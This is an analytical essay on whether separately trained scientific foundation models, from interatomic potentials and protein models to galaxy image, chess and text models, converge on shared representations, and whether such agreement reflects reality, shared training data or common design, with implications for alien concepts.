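Training one model on another's predictions makes the two somewhat similar. The distilled DeepSeek model, some direct versions of Orb V3 and probably ESM-IF1 were trained this way. None of these models is independent of its teacher, even if the two share no original records.

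Models can also inherit features by starting from another model's weights. Chorna and colleagues tested this with PET-MAD and 4,088 structures of lithium thiophosphate, a battery material. They adapted PET-MAD in four ways, ranging from adjusting only the final layers to retraining the whole network with a new output. They also trained a model of the same design from random weights.

PET-MAD and each of the four adapted models could reconstruct each other's features almost perfectly. The model trained from scratch had the highest reconstruction errors, though they were still moderate. PET-MAD's average energy error on this material fell from 208 millielectronvolts per atom to between 5 and 7 after adaptation, so the predictions changed far more than the features did.

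That contrast is weaker than it looks, because most of the improvement came from removing a constant offset, which requires no new features. PET-MAD's root-mean-square error was 210, barely above its average error of 208, so it must have been wrong by nearly the same amount on every structure. Errors in the forces, which an offset does not affect, fell by only about a quarter to a third. A more demanding task might have changed the network's features more.

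Still, the result is a reason for caution in counting models as independent evidence of convergence. Four potentials in the 59-model study have OMat24, MPtrj and sAlex as their listed training data. If their developers trained them on OMat24 first, as happened with several of the PET models, much of their similarity to potentials trained only on OMat24 could come from that first stage.

### Agreement that crosses databases

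Shared data does not easily explain the match between MoLFormer and Orb V3. MoLFormer trained on molecular strings, while the reference version of Orb V3 trained only on inorganic crystals, so they have no records or energy labels in common. Neither model learned from the other. A common sampling bias is also unlikely, because the QM9 test molecules come from a computer enumeration of possible structures rather than from compounds that chemists chose to make. Chemical formula is a more serious rival explanation than shared data.

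MACE-MP and MACE-OFF were also trained on different datasets, one of crystals and the other of organic molecules, computed with different density functionals. Yet MACE-MP's features reconstruct MACE-OFF's almost perfectly. The obvious alternative explanation is their shared architecture. An untrained MACE network might also reconstruct MACE-OFF's features quite well, but Chorna and colleagues did not test one.

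*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) includes such a control for vision and language models. Untrained networks of the same designs scored near zero on its measure of similarity, so architecture alone could not have produced the agreement between the trained networks. The control does not rule out shared data as the cause, because only the trained networks had any data. The paper acknowledges that fully independent training data are "unattainable" for foundation models, and uses "independently trained" for models with different designs, objectives and data selection.

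A defender of convergence can also argue that models may share a database because it records the world. The Protein Data Bank contains most of the protein structures anyone has measured, and two models that both learn haemoglobin's fold from it have learned something true. This argument is good for the content of the records but weaker for how often each protein appears. Haemoglobin would have the same fold if biologists had deposited it once instead of hundreds of times, but a model trained on the database would learn a different distribution of proteins. The argument is weakest for DFT energies, which depend on the approximation researchers choose.

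### An experiment with graded overlap

Measuring how much of the agreement comes from shared data would require training new models. Crystals would be the best material for a controlled test, since researchers can generate new ones and recalculate their energies with any functional. It could go as follows:

1. Take a large pool of crystals with energies from one functional and sort it into groups of near-copies. Keep some whole groups aside for testing.
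2. Build a base training set of 100,000 structures. Build four more of the same size that share 75, 50, 25 and 0 per cent of their groups with it.
3. Train two designs of similar size, such as MACE and Orb V3, on all five sets from three random starting points each. That makes 30 runs, and PET-MAD's 96,000 structures suggest that the sets would be large enough.
4. Save each model when it reaches the same error on the test crystals, so that accuracy does not vary with the data.
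5. Compare the models atom by atom on the test crystals, using both neighbour overlap and reconstruction errors. Use only one atom from each set of equivalent atoms, and compare the scores with those from composition alone and from untrained copies.

Shared records would explain most of the overlap between MACE and Orb V3 if it fell from 0.30 with identical training data to 0.05 with none in common, but very little if it fell only to 0.28. The same runs could be used to test whether data or design matters more, by comparing the overlap between two MACE models trained on separate data with the overlap between a MACE model and an Orb V3 model trained on identical data.

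Training sets drawn from one pool still share the same sampling bias and the same kind of labels, so each of these needs to be varied separately. To vary the sampling, one extra set could contain mostly oxides and another hardly any. To vary the labels, two more sets could keep the base structures, with one taking its energies from r2SCAN and the other from an existing potential instead of DFT. A drop in agreement for any of these sets would measure the effect of that one change.

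Protein data would be harder to separate. Arcadia Science likens biological foundation modeling to the older practice of comparing traits across species, where related species do not count as separate observations because they share ancestry. Splitting sequences at random would leave close relatives on both sides, so whole families would have to stay together. Even if one model were trained only on bacteria and another only on plants, their training data would share many families that are older than the split between the two groups. With natural proteins, researchers could reduce the overlap in steps but not eliminate it.

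## Does convergence show the structure of reality or shared bias?

If two models with no training data in common still arranged molecules alike, it would be natural to conclude that both had learned some chemistry. That conclusion rests on three premises:

1. Models trained separately, on different data and for different purposes, arrange the same inputs in similar ways.
2. So much similarity is unlikely to be a coincidence, so it probably has a common cause.
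3. The best candidate for the common cause is the world, because all the training data describe it.

Huh and colleagues relate their hypothesis to convergent realism, the philosophical view that science is converging on the truth. Hilary Putnam famously argued that only realism avoids making the success of science a miracle. *Two Wrongs Make One Right* (2025) presents this argument and a standard objection to it, underdetermination, which holds that two theories can make the same predictions but conflict about what nobody can observe.

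The argument about models starts from their agreement, which is a weaker starting point than the success of science that Putnam's argument relies on. Models can agree and still be wrong, as many interatomic potentials may be on unfamiliar molecules.

### Agreement between independent methods

Biologists face a similar problem when they reason from models they know to be false. *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins, 1966) proposed studying the same question with several models that simplify it differently. If the models lead to similar results, the result probably doesn't depend on any one simplification. Levins called such a result a robust theorem and wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". The philosopher William Wimsatt later extended the idea to measurements and experiments, where the reasoning again depends on the methods having different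 weaknesses.

One of Levins's examples shows how agreement can mislead. Two different population models both implied that species with a higher growth rate have smaller average populations. Levins traced both results to the same unintended feature: in these equations, a high growth rate also makes an overcrowded population crash faster. Adding deaths from outside predators can reverse the result. If r is the growth rate, K the number the environment can support and p the predation rate, the population x changes as

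dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K − px,

and settles at K(1 − p/r). With K = 100 and p = 0.1, it settles at 50 if r is 0.2 and at 90 if r is 1.

Two potentials trained on the same DFT energies could agree for a similar reason. Levins addressed this problem by varying the suspect assumption. His first two models of how species adapt to uncertain environments both ignored genetics, so he added a third that included it. But all his models shared one biological assumption, so their agreement could not test it.

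Philosophers disagree about how much robustness proves. According to *Socio-ecological webs and sites of sociality*, Levins did not intend robustness to guarantee truth. *Strategies of model building in population genetics* defends it as a tool for "if not confirmation, then something near enough".

A calculation with invented probabilities shows why independence matters. Suppose a researcher thinks that real chemistry and shared bias are equally likely explanations. Two potentials trained on the same energies would probably agree in either case, say with probability 0.95 if the explanation is real chemistry and 0.9 if it is shared bias. Their agreement would raise the probability of real chemistry only from 50 to 51 per cent. If a string model and a potential would agree with probability 0.6 under real chemistry but only 0.1 under shared bias, their agreement would raise it from 50 to 86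 per cent.

### Relations without objects

Structural realism is a more cautious form of realism. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) summarises it as the view that physics cannot reveal what the universe is made of, but that the mathematical structure of its best theories represents the structure of the world. John Worrall's standard example is Augustin Fresnel's theory of light. Physicists kept Fresnel's equations for reflection when they adopted electromagnetic theory, but dropped the elastic ether he had assumed. James Ladyman defends a stronger version, in which structure is what fundamentally exists.

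Structural realism fits the evidence about neural networks, because similarity scores compare only relations between inputs. But Fresnel's equations give exact quantities, whereas the best-supported agreement between models is about which inputs are neighbours. Gröger and colleagues describe their Aristotelian hypothesis as a refinement of the Platonic one, since models with the same geometry must have the same neighbours, but not the reverse. Exact distances match much less well, as You and colleagues also found. A structural realist could therefore claim only that models recover roughly which things resemble each other.

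### Rival explanations

The third premise is the easiest to challenge, because models have much more in common than the world they describe.

| Explanation of the agreement | Evidence that would favour it |
| --- | --- |
| The world | Models with different data, labels and designs still agree, and their agreement depends on properties that measurements confirm |
| Common data | Agreement drops as the training sets overlap less |
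| Common labels | Potentials share the known errors of the DFT functional they learned from, and potentials trained with another functional do not |
| Common design | Agreement depends more on architecture than on data, or untrained copies already agree |
| Measurement | Scores remain almost as high after shuffling the pairings |

Several of these explanations could each account for part of the agreement. Some of the agreement could also reflect real but trivial properties, such as a molecule's formula, which a model can encode without learning any chemistry.

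*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that convergence comes from common design. The team trained networks to predict what happens after an action in five simulated environments, such as a maze and a table with a rope. The predictors all had the same transformer design, but each received its images through a different frozen vision network. During training, the neighbours of the predictors that used SigLIP and MAE became more like those of a reference predictor that used DINOv2. All three of these vision networks are transformers. For the predictor that used ResNet, a convolutional network, similarity to the reference stayed near a low baseline.

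The ResNet version also did poorly on most of the tasks, and this poor performance could explain its low similarity to the reference. But in the maze it was still the least similar, even though it succeeded 76 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the versions with the three larger DINOv2 networks (72 to 74 per cent). Architecture is therefore a plausible cause, but so is the training target, which also differed because each predictor learned to predict its own vision network's features.

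### What a representation is about

Even if we ruled out every rival explanation in the table, we still wouldn't know what the models' vectors represent. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) use the disjunction problem, a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, to argue that similarity scores cannot settle this.

A brain state might occur whenever a person sees a dog, whenever a certain pattern of light reaches the eye, and sometimes when the person sees a horse in poor light. These correlations alone don't settle whether the state represents dogs, the pattern of light, or "a dog, or a horse in poor light". If it represented the last of these, the person would not be making an error when a horse triggered it. A theory based only on correlation therefore can't explain how a representation can be wrong.

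The same problem arises for MoLFormer's vector for ethanol, which corresponds to the substance, the string CCO and the formula C₂H₆O. Two models could have identical tables of similarities whether their vectors represented substances, strings or formulas. Landau and Keren conclude that the evidence fits a weaker claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

They also cite Gröger and colleagues' results on chance similarity as a practical example of the disjunction problem. The connection is loose, because calibration can correct for chance, but the disjunction problem would remain even if two models' similarities matched perfectly.

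One response to Fodor is that what a state represents depends on its function. In the classical version, functions come from evolution, which would rule out representation in neural networks. Landau and Keren prefer Nicholas Shea's account, in which functions can also come from learning and feedback. On this account, what a vector represents depends partly on how later parts of the system use it. Landau and Keren therefore call for tests of what representations do in particular tasks, and for mechanistic analysis of the networks.

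Lu and colleagues' charge edits in protein-folding models come close to this, because the predicted folds changed, which showed that later layers used the edited information. A similar test for a potential would start with a direction that distinguishes ethanol from dimethyl ether. If editing ethanol's vectors along this direction shifted the predicted energy and forces towards the ether's, the model would be using the direction to represent bonding. The direction would only be correlated with bonding if the predictions stayed the same.

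### The modest reading

Defenders of the Platonic hypothesis can reply that it is only the claim that models converge on a shared statistical model of the process that generates their data. Landau and Keren accept this as a possible reading, and Huh and colleagues' definitions support it. Under those definitions, an event can be anything that indexes observations, whether or not it has a physical meaning. In a footnote, Huh and colleagues suggest that the joint distribution of these indices could be the "platonic reality".

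The disjunction problem matters much less on this reading, because the claim is about probabilities, not about what a vector represents. However, the process that generates the data includes people and software as well as nature, and for most potentials it includes DFT calculations with the PBE functional. A potential that perfectly reproduced PBE's error about graphite would be an excellent model of its data, so shared bias would confirm the hypothesis rather than be an alternative explanation.

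The modest reading also does not easily explain agreement between models trained on different kinds of data, such as MoLFormer and Orb V3. Because their data come from different distributions, a defender would need to appeal to the chemistry behind both, which reintroduces the stronger claim about the world.

Huh and colleagues sometimes rely on that stronger claim. They suggest that larger models may hallucinate less because they are converging on an accurate model of reality, provided the training data are diverse and preserve enough information. But a model could match the statistics of its data perfectly and still reproduce every falsehood in them.

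### Galaxies with known properties

Comparing models on objects that scientists already understand partly avoids these problems. *The Platonic Universe* (Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues, 2025) did this with galaxies. It tested eleven families of models without training them further, and nine of the families had little or no previous training on astronomical data. The inputs were images from the James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) and two ground-based surveys, plus spectra, which record how a galaxy's light is distributed across wavelengths.

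Borrell and colleagues used linear fits to predict three properties of 45,000 galaxies from each image model's vectors: redshift (an indicator of distance), stellar mass, and the rate of star formation relative to that mass. Predictions from larger models' vectors were generally more accurate. They then tested whether models that encoded these properties well were also more alike, using neighbour overlap and CKA calibrated by shuffling.

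| Comparison | Neighbour overlap | CKA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adjacent sizes in one model family | Rises with physics accuracy (correlations of 0.68 to 0.72) | No clear trend |
| Each model with all the others | Rises with physics accuracy (0.43 and 0.46) | No clear trend |
| One model's vectors for images from different telescopes | Rises with physics accuracy | No clear trend |
| Images and spectra | Rises with physics accuracy | Borderline trend |

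The comparison between images and spectra is the best test of independence. The spectra went through Specformer, which was trained only on spectra according to an appendix, but the paper's table of models lists its training as contrastive. That training might have involved images, which would make the comparison less independent.

Images and spectra shared only 0.5 to 1.4 per cent of their neighbours, or one neighbour for every 7 to 20 galaxies. With 18,600 galaxies, chance overlap is about 0.05 per cent, so the agreement is well above chance but slight.

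Borrell and colleagues argue that images and spectra share almost no low-level statistics, so the agreement must come from shared physical content. But the colours in an image are a coarse summary of the spectrum, and both kinds of data may record brightness. Colour and brightness are physical properties, but they are easy for a model to pick up, much like a molecule's formula. Comparing the models with a baseline that uses only a galaxy's brightness in three colour bands would show how much of their agreement goes beyond these simple properties.

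The three reference properties are also indirect estimates. They come from a catalogue and were estimated by fitting template galaxies to each galaxy's brightness at many wavelengths, so they depend partly on the templates.

The models share at least one pattern that reflects a bias in the sample, which is that the directions predicting redshift and stellar mass partly coincide in their vectors. Borrell and colleagues attribute this mainly to a selection effect, because telescopes detect only the brighter distant galaxies, and these tend to be more massive. The linear fits that give these directions were trained on the same biased sample, so the pattern may come from the fits as well as from the models.

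To test whether physical content causes some of the agreement, Borrell and colleagues removed the directions that predict the three properties from two families of image classifiers. Neighbour overlap fell by 7 per cent on average and CKA by 21 per cent. Removing the same number of random directions raised neighbour overlap by 7 per cent and left CKA unchanged. This is better evidence than a correlation, but over 90 per cent of the neighbour overlap remained. The physical directions may also account for more of the variation between galaxies than random ones do, so a fairer control would remove other directions that account for the same amount.

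The DINOv3 family is an exception to the trend. Its smaller models learned from a single large teacher. As the size of these student models increased, their overlap with the teacher on ground-based images rose from 25 to 29 per cent, but overlap with models from other families fell from 24 to 15 per cent. Their physics accuracy did not fall, so a common teacher can make models more alike without bringing them closer to other accurate models. Borrell and colleagues excluded this family from most of the tests in the table, which makes the results look more favourable to convergence.

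### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces

Simulated planetary orbits allow a stricter test because researchers know the exact law that produced the data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on 10 million sequences of planetary positions. The transformer predicted new positions with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for a formula that matched its force predictions.

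In Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. The search produced five different formulas for five samples of solar systems. None was Newton's, and three did not include distance. A comparison model that received the true masses and positions led to the correct law every time.

The force test may have been unfair, though. A planet's path depends very little on its own mass, so the positions may not be enough to infer the mass needed to calculate the force. Testing acceleration would avoid this problem. Noisy predictions could also produce a different formula each time, so five formulas don't necessarily mean the network learned five laws.

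Vafa and colleagues also trained five kinds of network on the board game Othello. All five usually predicted legal moves, but after further training on new tasks, they tended to treat different boards with the same legal moves as alike. The networks shared this tendency despite their different designs, probably because predicting the next move does not require knowing the whole board. Vafa and colleagues did not compare the networks' internal vectors, but the result suggests that a common training task can lead different networks to learn the same incomplete picture of the world.

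*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the failure on orbits to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins with unrelated starting vectors, and the network only partly learned which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates, added noise during training and varied the number of past positions the network received. Masses played no role in their simulated orbits. The table shows how well linear fits recovered two kinds of quantity from the network's internal vectors.

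| Past positions | Force (R²) | Shape and orientation of the ellipse (R²) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |

The network encoded Newton's forces most clearly when it had two positions, and the ellipses Johannes Kepler used to describe orbits when it had 100, which also made its long-range predictions more accurate. Both descriptions are true of these orbits, so reality alone did not determine which one the network encoded more clearly. The difference is one of degree, since a linear fit could still recover about 90 per cent of the variation in the less prominent description.

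Liu and colleagues speculate that a network must learn the underlying law to predict far outside its training data. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) likewise argues for designing networks to learn mechanisms, but leaves open whether larger predictive models would learn them anyway.

### Two correct theories of a spring

In *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025) trained networks that could learn different formulations of mechanics. For each physical system, a network learns a function S of position x and velocity y. It then predicts acceleration from a weighted sum of 172 terms built from x, y and the derivatives of S.

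Physicists have two standard choices for S. The Hamiltonian adds kinetic and potential energy, and the Lagrangian subtracts potential from kinetic energy. For a unit mass on a spring of unit stiffness, they give

Hamiltonian: S = ½y² + ½x², acceleration = −∂S/∂x = −x

Lagrangian: S = ½y² − ½x², acceleration = (∂S/∂x)/(∂²S/∂y²) = −x.

Both predictions are correct, but the two functions group the spring's states differently. The Hamiltonian is ½ both at full stretch (x = 1, y = 0) and at full speed through the centre (x = 0, y = 1), while the Lagrangian is −½ in the first state and ½ in the second. A network that stored the Hamiltonian and one that stored the Lagrangian could both predict the motion perfectly but differ in which states they place close together.

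When Fu and colleagues trained networks on only a spring or a pendulum, more than 90 per cent learned a function resembling the Hamiltonian. After they added gravity and more complex systems, the networks shifted towards the Lagrangian. The number of important terms also fell, which fits Huh and colleagues' argument that learning more tasks leaves fewer possible solutions.

Fu and colleagues conclude that two AI scientists agree, because the main component of the terms' values correlated strongly across 50 networks that started from different random weights. But the terms add up to the predicted acceleration, so accurate networks would show some of this correlation anyway. The networks also had the same design. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their data came in coordinates that suit the Lagrangian, which could explain the shift toward it. Repeating the experiment with the momentum variables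 that the Hamiltonian requires would test this.

Researchers could test whether models of matter are converging on reality or on shared labels by using properties for which the PBE functional and experiments disagree, such as the attraction between layers of graphite. They would compare potentials trained on PBE with potentials trained on more accurate calculations. If the better potentials became more alike only within each group, each group would be converging on its own functional. If the two groups also became more alike, and the features they shared predicted the measured values, shared labels would be a poor explanation for the convergence.

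## What convergence implies for alien concepts

An alien concept is a way of grouping things that a model uses and that no human concept matches or easily expresses. Interatomic potentials, for example, could converge on features that predict measured values correctly even if chemists have no concept for them. Convergence still seems to make alien concepts unlikely, because if many different models arrive at the same picture of matter, people presumably have too. Whether this follows depends on how different from human concepts an alien concept is supposed to be.

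| Kind of alien concept | Example | What convergence would have to show to count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learnable: people lack it but could acquire it | "Isotope", for chemists before 1913 | The features that models share already match human concepts |
| Instrument-bound: people can apply it only with a computer | A weighted sum of 500 distances and angles that predicts whether a crystal is stable | The shared features follow rules short enough for people to apply unaided |
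| Untranslatable: no translation reaches it | None, by definition | Some map connects every feature a model uses to things that people can describe or measure |

Similarity scores between models are mainly relevant to untranslatable concepts, since a map between two models is a kind of translation. Those are also the hardest concepts to find evidence for, because a failed translation may only mean the method was poor. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in 1974 that if we could translate nothing a creature said, we would have no reason to think it was speaking a language. The evidence is better for a feature that changes a network's predictions, because researchers can at least list the inputs that activate it.

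### Natural abstractions

In a 2021 post on the forum LessWrong, *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth gave a reason why very different minds might share concepts. Most details of a physical system make no difference far away, so a short summary contains nearly everything that matters at a distance. For a gas, the summary might be its temperature, pressure and volume. The hypothesis is that human concepts are mostly summaries of this kind, and that a wide range of learning systems will find the same ones.

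Wentworth and David Lorell later gave the idea a mathematical form. Suppose X₁ and X₂ describe two distant pieces of a metal bar in full detail. One mind has a concept Λ, such as which metal the bar is made of, that can be worked out from either piece alone. Another mind has a concept Λ′ that captures everything the pieces have in common, so once Λ′ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. Then Λ′ must determine Λ. If Λ could still vary once Λ′ is known, working it out from X₁ would reveal something new about X₂, which contradicts the assumption about Λ′. When both concepts have both properties, each determines the other, so a translation between them must exist.

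The result assumes that the two minds make the same predictions about the pieces, and it covers only information that is repeated in many places. A metal's identity is repeated throughout a bar of it, but the rotation of one ethanol molecule's hydroxyl group is not repeated elsewhere. The translation could also be so complicated that only a computer could carry it out. The theorem is therefore an argument against untranslatable concepts, but it doesn't rule out concepts that we could use only with an instrument.

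Combined with the evidence from trained models, the case against alien concepts has four steps:

1. Separately trained models converge on one representation of the world.
2. They do so because of how the world is structured.
3. People learn from the same world, so they converge on that representation too.
4. Minds with the same representation have the same concepts.

The evidence for the first two steps is mixed, since the models agree mostly on which inputs are neighbours and share much of their training data. The other two steps could fail even if the first two held.

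### Chess concepts that people did not have

The third step needs comparisons with people, because MACE and Orb V3 could agree with each other without agreeing with chemists. Some of these comparisons are encouraging. For example, potentials arrange the elements much as the periodic table does, although they aren't given the table. Language models are less informative, because they are trained on human writing and would pick up human concepts in any case.

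Google DeepMind's AlphaZero is a better test because it learned chess only by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be predicted accurately from the network's internal vectors. People and AlphaZero evidently independently found some of the same structure in the game.

The match may get worse deeper in a network. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different model, a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent in its deeper ones. They call this a drift towards "alien representations". A more ordinary explanation is that the later layers discard information no longer needed to choose a move.

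Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched directly for concepts that people lack. Before it moves, AlphaZero compares many possible continuations. The researchers looked for directions in its internal vectors that scored higher along the continuation it chose than along those it rejected. They kept a direction only if an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn from examples of it, which removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then removed 27.1 per cent of the rest because AlphaZero's games did not explain those directions consistently better than human games did.

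Four grandmasters who have held world championship titles then tried puzzles based on 13 of the surviving concepts. They found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles. After studying its solutions, they found its move in 24 of 51 new puzzles. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked a pawn move that weakened the black king's position, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The weakness made a later queen sacrifice work. Strong players knew each of these ideas, but the combination was new to them.

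The improvement averaged 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which is too low for the changes they describe. Scores rose in eight cases, stayed the same in three and fell in two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. If each concept counts as one observation, those changes imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain is still more than twice that. However, no comparison group studied unrelated AlphaZero games, and they acknowledge that the lesson may partly have prompted the players to look for counterintuitive moves. They call the result a proof of concept.

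The study is reasonable evidence that learnable alien concepts exist, even in a game that people have analysed for centuries. It can't show how common concepts that are harder to learn are, because the teachability filter would have removed them. Many of the discarded candidates were probably familiar ideas or quirks of a single position.

### Protein features without a label

Protein models offer many more candidates. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) used sparse autoencoders to break the vectors in each layer of the smallest ESM-2 model into 10,420 features. They compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, an expert-annotated protein database. Up to 2,548 features per layer matched a known concept, such as a binding site, compared with at most 46 individual neurons. When they shuffled the model's weights, no features matched biological concepts, though hundreds still detected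 single amino acids.

Fewer than 20 per cent of the features overall received a label from Swiss-Prot concepts. The rest are not necessarily alien, since a feature can lack a label because the database is incomplete. One unlabelled cluster responded to glycosyltransferases, a well-known family of enzymes. Short functional patterns are especially poorly catalogued. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, the main database of such patterns in complex organisms had only about 350 entries in 2025.

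Larger models seem to contain more human concepts. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found features for 48.9 per cent of 476 Swiss-Prot concepts in the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2, compared with 15 to 20 per cent in the smaller version that Simon and Zou used. This supports the idea that better models move towards human concepts, but it measures only how many human concepts have a matching feature. The share of features that match no human concept could stay the same or grow, because a larger model may also learn more of those features.

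A written description is a weaker test than a database match, because a language model can produce a plausible description of almost anything. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) presents a set of 16,384 ESMC features, each with a description written by GPT-5 agents. Such a description also has to predict where the feature will be active in new proteins. Simon and Zou checked this for 1,200 features, using descriptions written by Claude.

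Labelled features often represent simple concepts. *RumiFold* (2026), which trains a language model to fold proteins, found that most labelled features detect membership of a protein family or domain from a few residues. Unlabelled features could likewise detect families that nobody has named, which would be new to biologists but easy to learn.

Some alien concepts could point to undiscovered biology. Adams et al. (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, treat features that predict a protein's properties but have no known function as hypotheses about unknown mechanisms. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* links features to previously uncharacterised residues that may stabilise nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. Experts still had to work out by hand what each feature meant. If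 experiments confirm that these residues stabilise the protein, the alien concept will have become an ordinary one, as "isotope" did.

### Where models draw their boundaries

The fourth step of the argument treats a shared representation as a shared set of concepts. Suppose two models both represent a molecule by its number of oxygen atoms and O–H bonds. Their vectors are identical, so any similarity score between them is perfect. But each model has a later layer that sorts the molecules into two groups, and the two layers use different rules.

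| Molecule | Vector | Rule A: has an O–H bond | Rule B: has an oxygen atom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Methanol | (1, 1) | Yes | Yes |
| Ethanol | (1, 1) | Yes | Yes |
| Propane | (0, 0) | No | No |
| Benzene | (0, 0) | No | No |
| Dimethyl ether | (1, 0) | No | Yes |

Dimethyl ether shows that one of the two models lacks the concept of an alcohol, though a chemist who saw only the first four results would think both had it. In that model, dimethyl ether's vector is exactly as far from the two alcohols as from propane and benzene, so these distances don't determine which group it belongs to. The boundary depends on how the model uses the vector, which is also why Landau and Keren think similarity alone cannot determine what a vector represents.

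Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, report a similar split in language models. They gave 14 models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions, and repeated part of the analysis with two larger models. They divided each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first predict whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that the models take in problems in similar ways but reason about them differently.

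Late-layer vectors are weak evidence for that conclusion. Those layers prepare the next token, and the models have different vocabularies, so the vectors could diverge even if the reasoning were the same. The paper also reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. Training may explain little of the agreement in the early layers, because untrained copies of the models were more alike (0.864) than the trained ones (0.612).

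The models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830). This fits the idea that models can agree because they miss the same things, as potentials may on unfamiliar molecules. But the pattern reversed on mathematics problems and almost vanished on common-sense ones. Averaged across the four subjects, the difference is only about 0.02, so some of the overall gap probably arises because the hard and easy problems have different mixes of subjects.

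### Translation without a dictionary

The best evidence against untranslatable concepts comes from text. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, translated vectors from one text model into another's space without any matched examples. Their method, vec2vec, starts with vectors for a million passages from one model and a million different passages from the other. It trains a translator to meet several conditions:

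- A second network cannot distinguish translated vectors from real ones.
- A vector translated into the other space and back returns to where it started.
- Passages keep their similarities to one another after translation.

Removing any of these conditions made the translator fail completely in the pair of models Jha and colleagues tested. They measured success by checking how often the real vector nearest to a translation belonged to the right passage, out of 800 candidates for tweets and 8,192 for everything else.

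| Test | Correct matches, by pair of models |
| --- | --- |
| Passages like those in training | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 1–100% |
| Passages translated to or from CLIP, which trained partly on images | 0–72% |

The results on familiar text are impressive, since a translator without matched examples can succeed only if the two spaces share some geometry. The perfect scores on medical records are less impressive, because they come from two models with the same underlying network, whose vectors for ordinary passages matched even without translation.

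Jha and colleagues limit their conjecture to models with the same training objective and the same modality. All the models they tested learned from human writing, so easy translation between them is weak evidence about a model trained on atomic coordinates. A harder test would be to translate between MoLFormer and Orb V3 without giving the translator any matched pairs of strings and structures.

A translation can also be close to the correct vector and still lose important information. Vec2vec's translations between two of the text models, Granite and GTE, had an average cosine similarity of 0.87 with the correct vectors and picked the right passage 95 per cent of the time. A baseline method reached 0.85 but almost never picked the right passage. The information that distinguishes passages evidently occupies a small part of the vector. The same could be true of potentials, where a single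 linear map leaves about 44 per cent of the variance unexplained. That variance may be noise, or it may contain the concepts that only one of the models has.

Even a perfect translation between two models' representations need not match their concepts one to one. Suppose one model stores the numbers of carbon and oxygen atoms in a molecule, and another stores the sum and difference of those numbers. Each pair can be calculated exactly from the other, but neither number in the second model is the carbon count.

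Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, found this kind of mismatch in vision models. They trained sparse autoencoders on pairs of models and scored translation and the matching of individual features separately. Training for translation gave 0.73 on translation and 0.22 on matching, while training for matching gave 0.14 on translation and 0.60 on matching. Without paired images, the features did not match at all, but pairing 1 per cent of the images raised the translation score to 0.73 and the matching score to 0.80.

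A difference in method could explain why Dhimoila and colleagues failed without pairs when Jha and colleagues succeeded. Dhimoila and colleagues matched the overall distributions of the vectors but did not require similarities between individual inputs to be preserved. Jha and colleagues did require this, and when they dropped the requirement, their correct matches fell from 91 per cent to zero.

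### Converging on something people lack

Several models could also converge on a concept that is alien to people. The nativeness axis, which runs from cellular proteins to random sequences in several protein models, may be a mild example. Biologists had no established concept for it, but they could describe it once they found it. The axis may also partly reflect which proteins the databases contain, so a concept that is new to people and common to many models is not necessarily a discovery about nature.

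Researchers could look for other examples in what remains of a model's vectors after they remove the human concepts. *PLM-eXplain* splits the vectors of two ESM-2 protein models and ProtBert into a part built from known attributes and a residual. If ProtBert's residual gave proteins the same neighbours as ESM-2's, the models would share something that the list of attributes leaves out. The list would have to include protein family, because otherwise relatedness alone could produce the match.

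Features that recur in this way would be good candidates for slow interpretation by experts, because they are less likely to be accidents of one training run. People could probably learn some of them. Others might reliably predict a protein's behaviour but be impossible to describe briefly, so biologists could use them only by running the model.
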